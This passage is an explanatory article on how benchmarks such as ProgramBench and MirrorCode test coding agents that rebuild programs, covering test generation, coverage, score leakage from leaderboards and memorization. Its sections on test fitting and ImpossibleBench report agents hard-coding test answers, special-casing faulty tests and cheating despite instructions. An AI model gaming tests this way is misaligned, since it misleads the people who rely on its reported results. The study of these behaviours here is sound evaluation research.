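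A computer can also choose the inputs. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) tests whether the code that a decompiler reconstructs from a compiled function behaves like the original. Its benchmark runs the original function under AFL++, a fuzzer, which changes inputs at random and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Every reconstructed version then runs on the inputs the fuzzer found, and nobody writes expected answers by hand. Random changes work less well on whole programs because they rarely produce a meaningful command line. Yang and colleagues call their method for ProgramBench "agent-driven fuzzing", but there a language model writes the tests.

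### ProgramBench's pipeline

The projects' own tests were mostly unsuitable. Of the 200 projects, 59 had none, and most of the tests in the other 141 were unit tests, which depend on the code's structure. Yang and colleagues therefore tried three ways to have an agent write new ones. A single prompt asking for a comprehensive suite produced an average of 27.8 tests per task. Six prompts, each about one area such as help text or configuration files, produced an average of 51.7. The third method, which they adopted, produced several hundred for a typical task.

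In this method, the agent can read the source code, the documentation and any existing tests. It writes some tests, measures their line coverage (the share of the program's source lines they run), then writes more tests to reach the lines they missed. In the source of cal, it would see the special case for September 1752 and add a test for that month. It also adopts existing tests that only run the finished program. These adopted tests make up about a fifth of the final total.

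Each test contains assertions, statements that must be true for the test to pass. A linter, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns, then flags tests with weak assertions, such as tests that check only the exit code, search the output for a fragment of fewer than 15 characters, or accept either of two results. The agent has to revise the flagged tests. Finally, Yang and colleagues run each test several times on the original program and discard it unless the program passes every time. They also discard any test that a dummy program passes, since a dummy does none of the original's work.

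The original program can fail a test of its own behavior because the agent writes the assertions, and the agent can misread the code or expect something that doesn't happen in the container. One reader of the published suites was alarmed to find that the original failed about a tenth of the tests in one suite. The suite lists those tests as ignored, so the filter appears to have caught them.

The final collection has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task and a range from 224 to 14,645. If one three-dollar run per task was enough, the whole collection cost at most $600 in model fees, or about a quarter of a cent per test.

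### How much of the program do the tests reach?

Yang and colleagues measured coverage themselves on 100 tasks instead of relying on the agent's measurements, and counted only each project's own code. The generated tests covered 79.7% of lines on average (median 86.2%). The projects' own tests covered 56.8% on average, even though many of them call internal functions directly and can run code that can't be reached from the command line.

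Many developers write only a few tests, however, so this is an easy comparison to win. Yang and colleagues made a stricter comparison on 12 of the harder projects whose developers maintain a serious suite of whole-program tests. The generated suites averaged 62.16% line coverage and the developers' suites 66.11%, according to the paper's text. The paper's figures for the individual projects give the generated suites a slightly higher average, 64.5%, but also show them trailing by more than ten points on four projects, not the two reported in the text. The generated tests for FFmpeg cover 46.7% of its lines, compared with 59.0% for the developers' tests. For Doxygen, which produces documentation from source code, the figures are 13.0% and 24.8%.

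A candidate gets the same score whether it implements a feature correctly, incorrectly or not at all if the tests never reach that feature's code. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), another benchmark for decompiled code, warns that untested branches are "silently *not* disconfirmed". The tests never reach 87% of Doxygen's lines.

Even full coverage can miss a simple mistake. A programmer might write the leap-year rule in cal as one line:

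`year % 4 == 0 && (year % 100 != 0 || year % 400 == 0)`

A test for February 2024 runs the line that checks for leap years, so the coverage tool marks it as covered. A candidate that treats every fourth year as a leap year still passes this test, because its answers differ from the reference program's only in some century years.

### What the assertions check

A test can also run a line without checking its effect. Yang and colleagues use the dummy pass rate, the share of a task's tests that a trivially wrong program passes, to estimate how often this happens. The linter reduced it from 18.5% to 3.7%. They then removed the tests the dummy still passed, which affected 24 tasks. Four leading models kept the same order on the stricter tests but scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower, so the looser tests would have given every model credit for a lot of wrong behavior. Even a test that rejects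 the dummy may accept a candidate that gets most things only nearly right.

One published test for the compression program zstd writes 4,096 random bytes to a file, has the candidate compress the file, and runs the candidate's `--test` option, which checks a compressed file for damage. The exit code must be zero. The test then overwrites one byte in the middle of the compressed file and runs the check again, which must now return a nonzero exit code.

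A program that always reports success or always reports damage fails this test. But the test checks only exit codes, a pattern the linter flags. The agent is supposed to revise flagged tests, but the final filter doesn't remove tests for being flagged. The candidate also checks a file that it made itself, so it could pass without using zstd's format, for example by storing the bytes uncompressed with a checksum. Other tests may well check the format.

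The test also isn't fully deterministic. It always overwrites the byte with 255, and because random data hardly compresses, the byte is already 255 in about one run in 256. The overwrite then leaves the file intact, and even the original program fails the test. An evaluator who ran the test ten times before accepting it would have about a 4% chance of noticing this.

### Exact output in MirrorCode

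A ProgramBench test pairs an input x with a condition a that the original's result satisfies. The candidate passes if

a(Q(x)) is true.

This can be much weaker than Q(x) = P(x). The DuckDB test described earlier accepts any output that contains "Bob" and not "Alice", even if the rest of the table is wrong. Some tests are as strict as equality, such as an FFmpeg test that compares a fingerprint of the entire output.

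MirrorCode always requires standard output and standard error to match the reference program's exactly, so a missing space or a differently worded error message is a failure. This avoids the problem of weak assertions, because nobody has to write any. But the comparison doesn't cover exit codes or files that a program creates, both of which ProgramBench's tests can check.

Epoch AI takes its tests from three sources: the original program's test suite, real-world data, and cases generated with the help of a language model. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, some of which the agent may see. A developer's test suite often includes tests for past bugs, while real-world data contains inputs that people actually give the program.

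A task counts as solved only if the candidate passes every test. The best copies of gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands, passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an edge case in a rarely used command for editing date annotations. Epoch AI calls these copies near-perfect but concedes that, strictly, they don't solve the task.

### When is a test unfair?

Stricter tests are more likely to require something the agent couldn't have known. OpenAI found an example in SWE-bench Pro, the bug-fixing benchmark. The task was to print entries of a table of contents, and the example in the prompt had one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the prompt failed. If the agent had been able to run a reference program, it could have printed an entry and counted the spaces.

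ProgramBench relies on this remedy. Yang and colleagues count any behavior of the original program as fair to test if it is observable and the same on every run. They considered separating meaningful behavior from accidents of the implementation, but after several rounds of labeling they concluded that the distinction was too subjective. For example, the eighth decimal digit matters if the program calculates a satellite's path, but it may not matter in other programs.

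Researchers who evaluate bug fixes don't have this option. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that two valid fixes can return different permissible outputs, so a difference from the reference fix is only a reason to look more closely. It cites PatchDiff, a study in which people inspected the differences and could answer "uncertain". ProgramBench's rule makes such inspection unnecessary, but it can count harmless differences as failures.

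For example, the last decimal digit of a sum can depend on the order of addition. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. An agent can see the last digit the original prints, but to reproduce it on other inputs, it has to work out the order in which the original adds its numbers. The order of output can cause similar trouble, because many programs keep data in hash tables, which store items in an order that looks arbitrary. Go and Rust normally vary this order from run to run, so the filter removes any test that depends on it. A C program may print the same arbitrary order every time, in which case the test stays.

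Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks for such problems. They found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the program's documentation. In five tasks, the output could plausibly depend on rounding or similar details: a calculator, a plotting tool, two programs for geographic data, and the molecular simulator GROMACS. They found that none of the tests for these five checked such output. Most of these tests check options, file formats and text. That makes them fair, but it also means a copy of GROMACS might pass without simulating molecules accurately.

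The first finding is open to dispute. A critic reported that the tests for seqtk, a tool for processing genetic sequences, use two subcommands that the material given to the agent doesn't mention. One finds runs of a repeated letter and the other counts short sequences. If the report is right, the agent could have run them only by guessing their names, while the test writer had read the source code. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage can lead to tests of obscure behavior, but they think such tests make a task harder, not impossible.

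The developers of MirrorCode choose programs that are fair to rebuild. According to Yang and colleagues, they hand-picked the four programs in an early version, choosing ones that a human engineer could feasibly rebuild under similar conditions and whose behavior and documentation were closer to a specification than to a puzzle. This takes time and the subjective judgment that ProgramBench's designers wanted to avoid. It also leaves out the badly documented programs that companies may most want to replace. But both benchmarks count a task as solved only if every test passes, so an agent that passes 769 tests still fails if it misses one more that nobody could reasonably anticipate. MirrorCode's selection is therefore safer for a pass-or-fail score, while ProgramBench's rule does less damage when the score is the share of tests passed.

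### What a perfect score implies

Suppose a candidate disagrees with the original on a share p of inputs, and the tests are independent random draws from those inputs. By the formula given earlier for failed cheating attempts, the chance of a perfect score on a median task, with 770 tests, falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/770) ≈ 0.0039.

A perfect score would then show, with 95% confidence, that the candidate fails on less than about 0.4% of inputs. The limit would be 1.3% for the smallest suite, with 224 tests, and 0.02% for the largest. Even within the 0.4% limit, a script that calls the program 10,000 times a day could get up to 39 wrong results a day.

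However, the agent wrote ProgramBench's tests to reach new lines of code rather than drawing them at random, so rare features probably get more attention than they would in everyday use. That may make the suite harder than ordinary work, in which case the 0.4% limit is too pessimistic for a typical user. But the tests overlap. Twenty tests of one option may all pass or fail for the same reason, and if the 770 tests were worth only 77 independent ones, the limit would rise to 3.8%. A single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the tests, and a related model that writes a candidate may overlook the same inputs. Nobody knows how these effects balance, so the 0.4% can't serve as an estimate of the real failure rate. MirrorCode's real-world data comes closer to a sample of actual use, but it is only one of three sources.

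Testing can prove that two programs are equivalent only if it covers every input in a finite domain, as *Revisiting Re-executability* (2026) notes, citing earlier work on decompilation. Testing every input would take about eight months for the absolute-value program and is infeasible for a program that reads text files. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* treats its match rate as an upper bound because some of the versions that matched on every tested input would differ on others.

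An evaluator can lower that bound by searching for differences from the reference program once the candidate is written. *Revisiting Re-executability* uses the original binary to search for differences that the supplied tests missed, and CodeARC's testing tools do something similar for small functions. ProgramBench fixes its tests beforehand, so every candidate faces the same ones. Tailoring the search to each candidate would make scores harder to compare, but a pass would be stronger evidence that the candidate matches the reference.

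### Speed, memory and security

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't measure speed, memory use or disk space. Comparing outputs doesn't reveal any of these, and small test files can hide even extreme differences. Suppose a candidate removes duplicate lines by comparing every line with every other. It needs about 10,000 comparisons for a file of 100 lines, which nobody would notice, but about a trillion for a file of a million lines, which would take almost three hours at 100 million comparisons per second.

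Running times vary too much for a test to require an exact match. An evaluator could run both programs on the same machine and allow the candidate, say, ten times as long as the original. Yang and colleagues suggest adding system constraints to the tests in future.

Security is harder to test by comparing a candidate's output with the original's. One of the 200 originals is age, a program that encrypts files. It uses new random values on every run, so the encrypted file is always different and a test can't check for an exact match. A test could have the candidate encrypt a file and decrypt it again, but a candidate that only reversed the order of the bytes would pass. A better test would have the candidate decrypt a file that the original had encrypted, which requires the real method. Even that wouldn't show whether the candidate's own random values are unpredictable when it encrypts. If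 they aren't, an attacker may be able to read the files.

Copying can also preserve a weakness. If the original visibly and consistently mishandles a malicious file, ProgramBench's rule makes that behavior part of the specification, and a candidate could fail a test for handling the file safely.

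## Can an agent fit its answer to the tests instead of the program?

If an agent knows a test's input and expected output, it can pass that test without learning anything about how the program works. Suppose the visible tests for the calendar program cal cover 60 different months. The agent could submit a lookup table, a program that stores the 60 printed calendars and prints the one that matches the input. It would pass every visible test but fail any hidden test on a month that isn't in the table.

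Agents do write programs that fit the tests instead. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of the test inputs. Such programs rarely pass hidden tests that use other inputs. *X-Coder* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 700 solutions by a model trained on programming-contest problems. Of these, 56 hard-coded the sample inputs and outputs, and four printed a constant or a crude guess. All but one of these 60 failed every hidden test, and the one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm.

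### Why the inputs must stay secret

The test inputs must stay secret for as long as the agent can both run the original program and change its submission. An agent that knew the inputs could run the original on each one, store the outputs and submit the table. With 1,000 inputs at 5 milliseconds each, this would take five seconds. The candidate program receives the inputs during grading, when it can no longer run the original. In a typical machine-learning competition, by contrast, contestants receive all the test inputs, such as a set of photographs, and the organizers withhold only the correct labels.

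The agent must also be unable to guess the hidden tests' inputs. For the years 1 to 9999, cal can print only 119,988 different months. An agent could record them all in ten minutes, and at about 200 bytes each they would fill 24 megabytes. This table would pass every hidden test that asks for a single month, because it would match the original for every month. A program that reads text files has far too many possible inputs to record. But where ProgramBench supplies a hidden test's input file, only the command line is secret, so an agent could run the original on each such file with the most common options and store the results.

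### Visible tests and the gap

Epoch AI lets agents in MirrorCode score themselves on the visible tests while they work, but hides an average of 34% of the tests. If a program has 1,000 tests and 340 are hidden, a lookup table of the visible tests' answers passes the other 660 but doesn't solve the task. The hidden tests also catch subtler fitting. A candidate that passes all the visible tests but is wrong on 1% of similar inputs has about a 3% chance of passing 340 independent hidden tests (0.99³⁴⁰ ≈ 0.03).

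In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues show the agent no tests, so it has none to fit its answer to. It has to make up its own by running the original program, with no hint about which features the grader checks. MirrorCode's agents get that hint from visible tests, but they fix exactly the failures they can see, so their score on those tests soon stops being a good measure of quality.

Much of this fitting is hard to distinguish from ordinary programming. *The Verification Horizon* defines "visible-test overfitting" as behavior specialized to the visible tests, such as code that checks for a particular file name or expected string. In one example, from the date library Carbon, the agent based a condition in the code on a setting that a visible test happened to use. The condition might work in general or only for that test.

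An evaluator can measure the overall effect by comparing a candidate's pass rates on the visible and hidden tests:

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden.

If the evaluator splits one pool of tests at random, a program that the agent has not fitted to the visible tests should pass the visible and hidden tests at nearly the same rate. With 660 visible tests, 340 hidden tests and a pass rate of 90%, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about two percentage points, so a gap of five points or more would be hard to explain without some fitting.

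Zhao and colleagues measured this gap on 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking one feature. An average of 93 hidden tests combine these features. For a database, one visible test might check that a query can join two tables and another that a query can group rows, while a hidden test checks a query that does both.

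Nearly all the agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. For Anthropic's agent Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was roughly 43 to 48 points under each of three strategies for revising its work. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, and further rounds of revision did not reliably close them. The gap also grew with program size. Zhao and colleagues report that its 90th percentile, the level only one run in ten exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

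A query that joins and groups is harder than one that does either, so a database built honestly but left unfinished would also show a gap. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far when they regard any positive gap as reward hacking on the grounds that the specification already requires the combinations. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". In that work, a solution counts as a hack only if it passes the visible tests and a monitor also finds that it copies values from them or returns fixed answers. The agents in SpecBench had no working original to run. An agent in MirrorCode can try any combination of features on the reference program, so its gap may well be smaller.

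### What a score gives away

The agent doesn't see its hidden score while it works, but its developers see a score afterwards and can use it to change the agent before they submit again.

A pass count over 1,000 tests has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most log₂(1001) ≈ 10 bits of information. A bare pass or fail carries at most one bit, and a list of which tests passed can carry 1,000. Even so, if two versions of a candidate program differ in only one option and get different counts, the tests must use that option, and the developers can then run the original to learn its correct behavior. Developers with no other clues would need more than 1,100 submissions, at 10 bits each, to recover all the hidden inputs, because there are about 2¹¹⁴⁰⁰ ways to choose 1,000 tests from a million plausible inputs.

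*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2018) shows how much a contestant can learn from a single number. In many competitions on the website Kaggle, contestants submit a probability for each possible label, and the site reports the log-loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the contestant gave to the correct label. A perfect submission has a loss of zero.

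Suppose there are two test images and three possible labels, A, B and C. For image 1, the contestant submits the probabilities e⁻², e⁻¹ and the remainder, about 0.50. The penalty is then 2 if the correct label is A, 1 if it is B and 0.70 if it is C. For image 2, the contestant submits e⁻⁸, e⁻⁴ and the remainder, about 0.98, with penalties of 8, 4 and 0.02. The reported loss is the average of the two penalties:

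| | Image 2 is A | Image 2 is B | Image 2 is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
| Image 1 is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| Image 1 is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

All nine values are different. If the site reports a loss of 3, image 1 must be A and image 2 must be B.

Whitehill did this in a 2017 competition to classify cervical scans, which had three labels and 512 test images. He recovered up to six labels per submission. Six labels have 3⁶ = 729 possible combinations, or about 9.5 bits, nearly as much information as a pass count over 1,000 tests can carry. After 98 rounds he had all 512 labels, a loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848, without training a classifier or even downloading the training images. He fell to 225th when the organizers scored everyone on a larger test set, because he had only uniform guesses for the three-quarters of it outside the original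 512 images.

Rounding the reported score makes this attack less effective. Whitehill simulated a harder case, in which the site scores only an unknown part of the test set. The attacker recovered 94% of the labels on average when the site reported five decimal places, and 39% when it reported one, which is not much better than the third expected from random guessing.

### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

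*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that reveals less. It shows a new score only if the submission beats the contestant's previous best by more than a fixed step η, and it rounds that score to a multiple of η. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

On an ordinary leaderboard, a contestant can submit random guesses, keep those that score better than average and combine them by majority vote. With k submissions and n test items, this inflates the reported score by an amount of order √(k/n). For the Ladder, Blum and Hardt prove that the error is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3), and that no method can guarantee an error below order (log k / n)^(1/2). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 with the same test items multiplies the inflation on an ordinary leaderboard by about 10, but the Ladder's error bound by only 1.26.

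The proof relies on the Ladder rarely reporting a new score. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by η at most about 1/η times, and every other submission gets the previous score back. The contestant can therefore receive only a limited number of different sequences of replies. The proof bounds the chance of a misleading test score for each sequence, then adds up the bounds.

The guarantee is weak for a benchmark of this size. With 1,000 tests, 100 submissions and the best choice of η, their formula gives an error bound of about 33 percentage points at 95% confidence. The Ladder did much better in practice. When Blum and Hardt simulated the majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder's score was hardly more inflated than luck alone would make the best of the random guesses. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred,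 and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle.

The Ladder assumes that each contestant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also suits MirrorCode badly, because going from 999 passed tests to 1,000 turns an unsolved task into a solved one, but this improvement is smaller than any step size that would protect the tests.

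*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents another remedy, Thresholdout, for analysts who keep checking ideas against the same held-out data. In a benchmark, the visible tests would be the open data and the hidden tests the holdout. Thresholdout compares each submission's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, it returns the visible score, which the developers already know. If they differ by more than a threshold that includes random noise, it returns the hidden score, also with noise, and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

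To answer m queries to within τ, with probability at least 1 − β, it needs a holdout whose size is of order

(ln(m/β) / τ²) · min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The number of queries m appears only inside logarithms, so developers can ask a great many questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting. Dwork and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 examples with random labels, where no method can truly be right more than half the time. When an analyst used an ordinary holdout both to choose variables and to measure the result, the reported accuracy was over 63%. With Thresholdout, it stayed close to 50%.

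They also give a simpler rule. If a fixed analysis has probability β of producing a misleading result, then after k bits of feedback from the holdout the probability is at most 2ᵏβ. This favors reporting only whether a candidate passed every test. A candidate that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes 1,000 independent tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Suppose a team submits 100 such candidates and stops at the first pass. Until then, every reply is "fail", so the team learns almost nothing, and the chance that any of the 100 passes is at most 0.4%. If the team saw a pass count each time, it would have up to 990 bits of feedback by the last submission, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

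### Leaderboards and training

These calculations matter if a company submits a new version of its agent every few weeks, or adjusts the instructions and tools on the same tasks until the score improves. Either practice can inflate the score even if no one intends to cheat. The calculations don't apply to a single run in which the agent submits once.

Training on the same tasks leaks far more information about the hidden tests. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and earns a reward for each attempt, which could be the share of hidden tests passed. The median task has 770 hidden tests, so one reward carries up to 9.6 bits, and 1,000 attempts at each of ProgramBench's 200 tasks could reveal almost two million bits. The model could learn what passes the hidden tests without seeing them. Yang and colleagues note that their method can also produce training tasks. Developers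 who use it for that should train and evaluate on different programs.

An evaluator with a reference program can also make new tests regularly, a remedy that most competitions lack. Dwork and colleagues say the only known safe approach had been to collect fresh held-out data each time. This is expensive if people have to label the data, but new tests for a reference program are so easy to make that ProgramBench's designers could replace the hidden ones regularly and keep the old ones only to compare scores over time.

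### How willing are agents to exploit tests?

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) measures how often agents do this, using tasks whose tests no program can pass while following the specification. In one example, the agent has to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, but a test requires the function to say that 7 is not prime. The tasks come from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short contest problems. In the "one-off" version, a language model has changed one expected value in the tests. In the "conflicting" version, it has added a test that contradicts an existing one. The agent can read and edit the tests, but it is told to leave them alone, follow the written specification and stop if a test is wrong. It can pass only by violating these instructions, so every pass counts as cheating, whatever the agent intended.

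OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. Developers have since replaced these models, so the effects of the test conditions are more useful now than the rates themselves:

- **Instructions.** On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. For o3, the strictest instructions still left a rate of 33%.
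- **Access to tests.** Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped some of the cheating.
- **Repeated attempts.** Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.
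- **A way out.** When agents could report that a task was flawed and stop, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

These rates don't predict how often agents will cheat in MirrorCode. Its expected outputs come from the original program, so an honest solution always exists. Agents should also handle conflicts differently, following the specification over the tests in *ImpossibleBench* but the program's output over the manual in a reference-program task. MirrorCode comes closest to *ImpossibleBench* when an agent has failed the same visible tests many times and sees no honest way to pass them.

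### Deterrence and disclosure

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three newer models on the LiveCodeBench tasks from ImpossibleBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (22%), Claude Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 (3%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120 (2%). Every cheat was code written to fit the one faulty test, often in effect a lookup table with a single entry. No model passed a conflicting task, which a single special case can't satisfy. Agents usually cheated early, at a median of the fourth turn, and in 16 of 55 cases they cheated before running any tests.

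Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the one-off tasks:

| Added sentence | Tasks with cheating, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will check the transcript for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests | 1 |

The results are unlikely to be due to chance. With the sentence about recording, Sonnet stopped cheating on 16 tasks and started on none. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of this would be 1 in 65,536. Sonnet passed 28 or 29 of the 30 solvable tasks with each added sentence, and 29 with none. The plain rule worked best although it mentions no observer, so the prospect of being observed can't fully explain the effect.

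Ghosh also checked whether the warning only moved the cheating elsewhere. He told Sonnet that the session was recorded but gave it an extra tool that he falsely described as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and did not use that tool to write the cheat in any of them.

In 52 cheating runs, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned the special case while working. But when Ghosh asked for a final report on the changes and "anything they should know", the models disclosed it in all 55 cheating runs, including three by Haiku. An AI judge that read only these reports caught all 55 and wrongly flagged 5 of 202 honest runs.

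The evidence comes from short, single-function tasks and one company's models, and Ghosh tested most of the sentences only on Sonnet. The judge was also a Sonnet model, Sonnet 5.5. In ProgramBench's open-internet experiment, agents often cheated despite a written ban and a warning about a judge. An evaluator who relies on such a sentence would still need hidden tests, but adding it and asking for a final report take almost no effort.

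## Does the agent already remember the original code?

A language model may have learned the original program's code during training. Developers train models on large amounts of public code, and most of the programs in these benchmarks are open source. The median original in ProgramBench is 7.9 years old and has 2,124 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, so its code was probably public long before developers trained the models being tested.

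No sandbox can stop a model from remembering the original code. Execute-only permission, a blocked network and a separate grading environment limit what the agent can reach from its container, but the model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. ProgramBench's prompt tells the agent to rely on observation even if it recognizes the program, but the agent can break this rule without running any suspicious commands.

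A model can remember a program in different ways. If it has seen the source of the calendar program cal, it might write out the code line by line, or it might remember only the design, such as a table of month lengths with a special case for September 1752. Or it might know from an encyclopedia that cal leaves out eleven days that month. Most people would call the first copying and the last general knowledge, which a human engineer might also have. But in all three cases the agent gets September 1752 right without running the original, so the score is weaker evidence of how well it explores an unfamiliar program.

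### Asking a model to continue the text

The most direct test for memorization gives a model the beginning of a text and checks whether it produces the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) examined this test on seven models with published weights. The texts were math problems, but the difficulties it found also apply to code. In the main setting, a model received the first 60% of a problem's words. The test flagged the problem as memorized if the model's continuation and the true ending had a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75, which means they shared most of their words in the same order.

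Many of the flagged endings were predictable. The test flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight words left, but on only 5.5% of those with 25 or more. Anand also tried problems from a 2026 contest, newer than all seven models. Given 80% of the words, the models still completed 6.2% of these problems exactly, because such problems tend to end with a stock request like "Find m+n". Code can be just as predictable. Any competent model can continue `31, 28, 31, 30` into the full list of month lengths, even if it was never trained on the source of cal.

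The test can also miss exposure. Another team found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could finish 54.6% of one benchmark's problems word for word. Anand tested two models that their developer had made by further training Qwen2.5-Math models. After excluding endings that other model families could also produce, he found recall on at most 3.4% of the problems. The newer models may still benefit from having seen the problems even if they can no longer recite them, though Anand says his results don't prove this.

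A model may also refuse the test. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), which tests coding agents on changes to existing repositories, Claude Opus 5 refused to reproduce source code verbatim in a third of the sampled cases. An evaluator who counted those refusals as failures to recall the code would underestimate what the model remembers.

Anand recommends giving the model at most 60% of the text and leaving at least 15 words for it to produce. He also recommends comparing the results with those for texts too new for the model to have seen, and with those from other families of models on the same text. For a reference program, an evaluator could use passages of unusual logic from the middle of the source and compare the results with those for passages from a similar, newer program. Even then, Anand would treat a negative result as weak evidence.

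### What MirrorCode's screen can show

Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for memorization. It reports that agents rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild programs that showed evidence of memorization. Epoch AI infers that memorization did not dominate the results, but says it may have contributed.

The failures show that remembering some of a program's code isn't enough to rebuild it. The successes show that agents can rebuild a program without remembering its code, provided the screen didn't miss any such memory. Neither finding measures how much memory helps. If agents solved 3 of 15 programs that passed the screen and 8 of 10 that it flagged, both findings would hold, but memory could still account for much of the score.

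Comparing the two success rates would be more informative, but the programs would have to be equally difficult. Well-known programs may be both larger and easier to remember, because more copies of their code are online. In this invented example with 40 programs, memory raises the success rate by 20 percentage points at either size:

| | Passed the screen | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small programs | 9 of 15 solved (60%) | 4 of 5 solved (80%) |
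| Large programs | 0 of 5 solved (0%) | 3 of 15 solved (20%) |
| All programs | 9 of 20 solved (45%) | 7 of 20 solved (35%) |

An evaluator has to compare programs of similar size and difficulty, because the last row alone would suggest that memory doesn't help at all. There are few pairs that similar among the 25 programs.

*BOBA* makes this kind of comparison with more data. For each model, it compares the pass rate on repositories that the model can reproduce almost verbatim with the pass rate on the rest:

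| Model | Memorized repositories | Difference in pass rate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56 | −4.6 | −17.6 to +7.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 | +8.9 | −4.6 to +21.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 | +10.6 | −7.3 to +28.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 | −7.2 | −24.4 to +10.5 |

Every interval includes zero, so there is no clear sign that memorization helps. But the intervals are wide. The one for Opus 4.8 includes an advantage of 28 points, and *BOBA* cautions that "nonsignificance is not equivalence". These agents can also see the repository's current code, so memorization should help them less than it would help an agent that has to rebuild a program without seeing its source.

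Epoch AI's cautious wording is therefore justified. Its evidence suggests that agents probably don't succeed only by reciting code, but it doesn't show how much remembering the code raises their scores.

### Changing the programming language

An evaluator can prevent verbatim copying by requiring a different programming language from the original's. An agent that remembers the C source of cal can't submit it as a Python program, but it can translate the code or write new Python around the same table and special case. The algorithm, the division into functions, the order in which the program checks its options and the text of its error messages all survive the change of language.

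Yang and colleagues reran ProgramBench with this requirement, expecting it to stop models from reproducing code from their training data. Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and hardly changed for four other models. Each of the three GPT models improved by 4.2%, which could mean percentage points (a test pass rate of 40% would become 44.2%) or a relative gain (40% would become 41.7%).

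Remembered code can't explain a gain, since banning the original's language only makes such code harder to use. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may not be good at picking a language that suits the task or their own abilities, so the rule can push them toward a better choice. Python was always allowed, because none of the originals is a Python program, and its share of the runs rose from 36% to 51% under the rule. The drop for the two Claude models has at least two possible causes. They may have lost the use of remembered code, or they may have had to use a language they program less well in.

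In the main experiment, agents chose the language freely, and half of all runs already used a different one from the original's. The requirement to use a different language may therefore have affected only the other half, in which case an average drop of three points would mean a drop of about six points in those runs. The free choices are also some evidence against wholesale copying, because an agent that could recite the original would have little reason to translate it.

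For its leaderboard, Epoch AI chooses the languages agents must use, and has them rebuild each of 15 programs in two, usually Go and Ada. Ada dates from around 1980 and is used mostly in aviation, rail and defense, and models have seen much less of it in training than Go. An agent is unlikely to remember an Ada version of a bioinformatics toolkit, because probably nobody has published one.

A lower score in Ada wouldn't prove that agents relied on memory in Go, since they may just be worse at Ada. An evaluator could separate the two effects by using programs whose originals are in Go, some memorized (m) and some not (u), and computing

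D = (Go_m − Ada_m) − (Go_u − Ada_u),

where each term is the success rate on that group in that language. Weakness in Ada should lower both groups about equally and cancel out. If agents copy remembered Go code, D will be positive. But D can't detect memory of a program's design, because that helps in both languages.

### Comparing the finished code with the original

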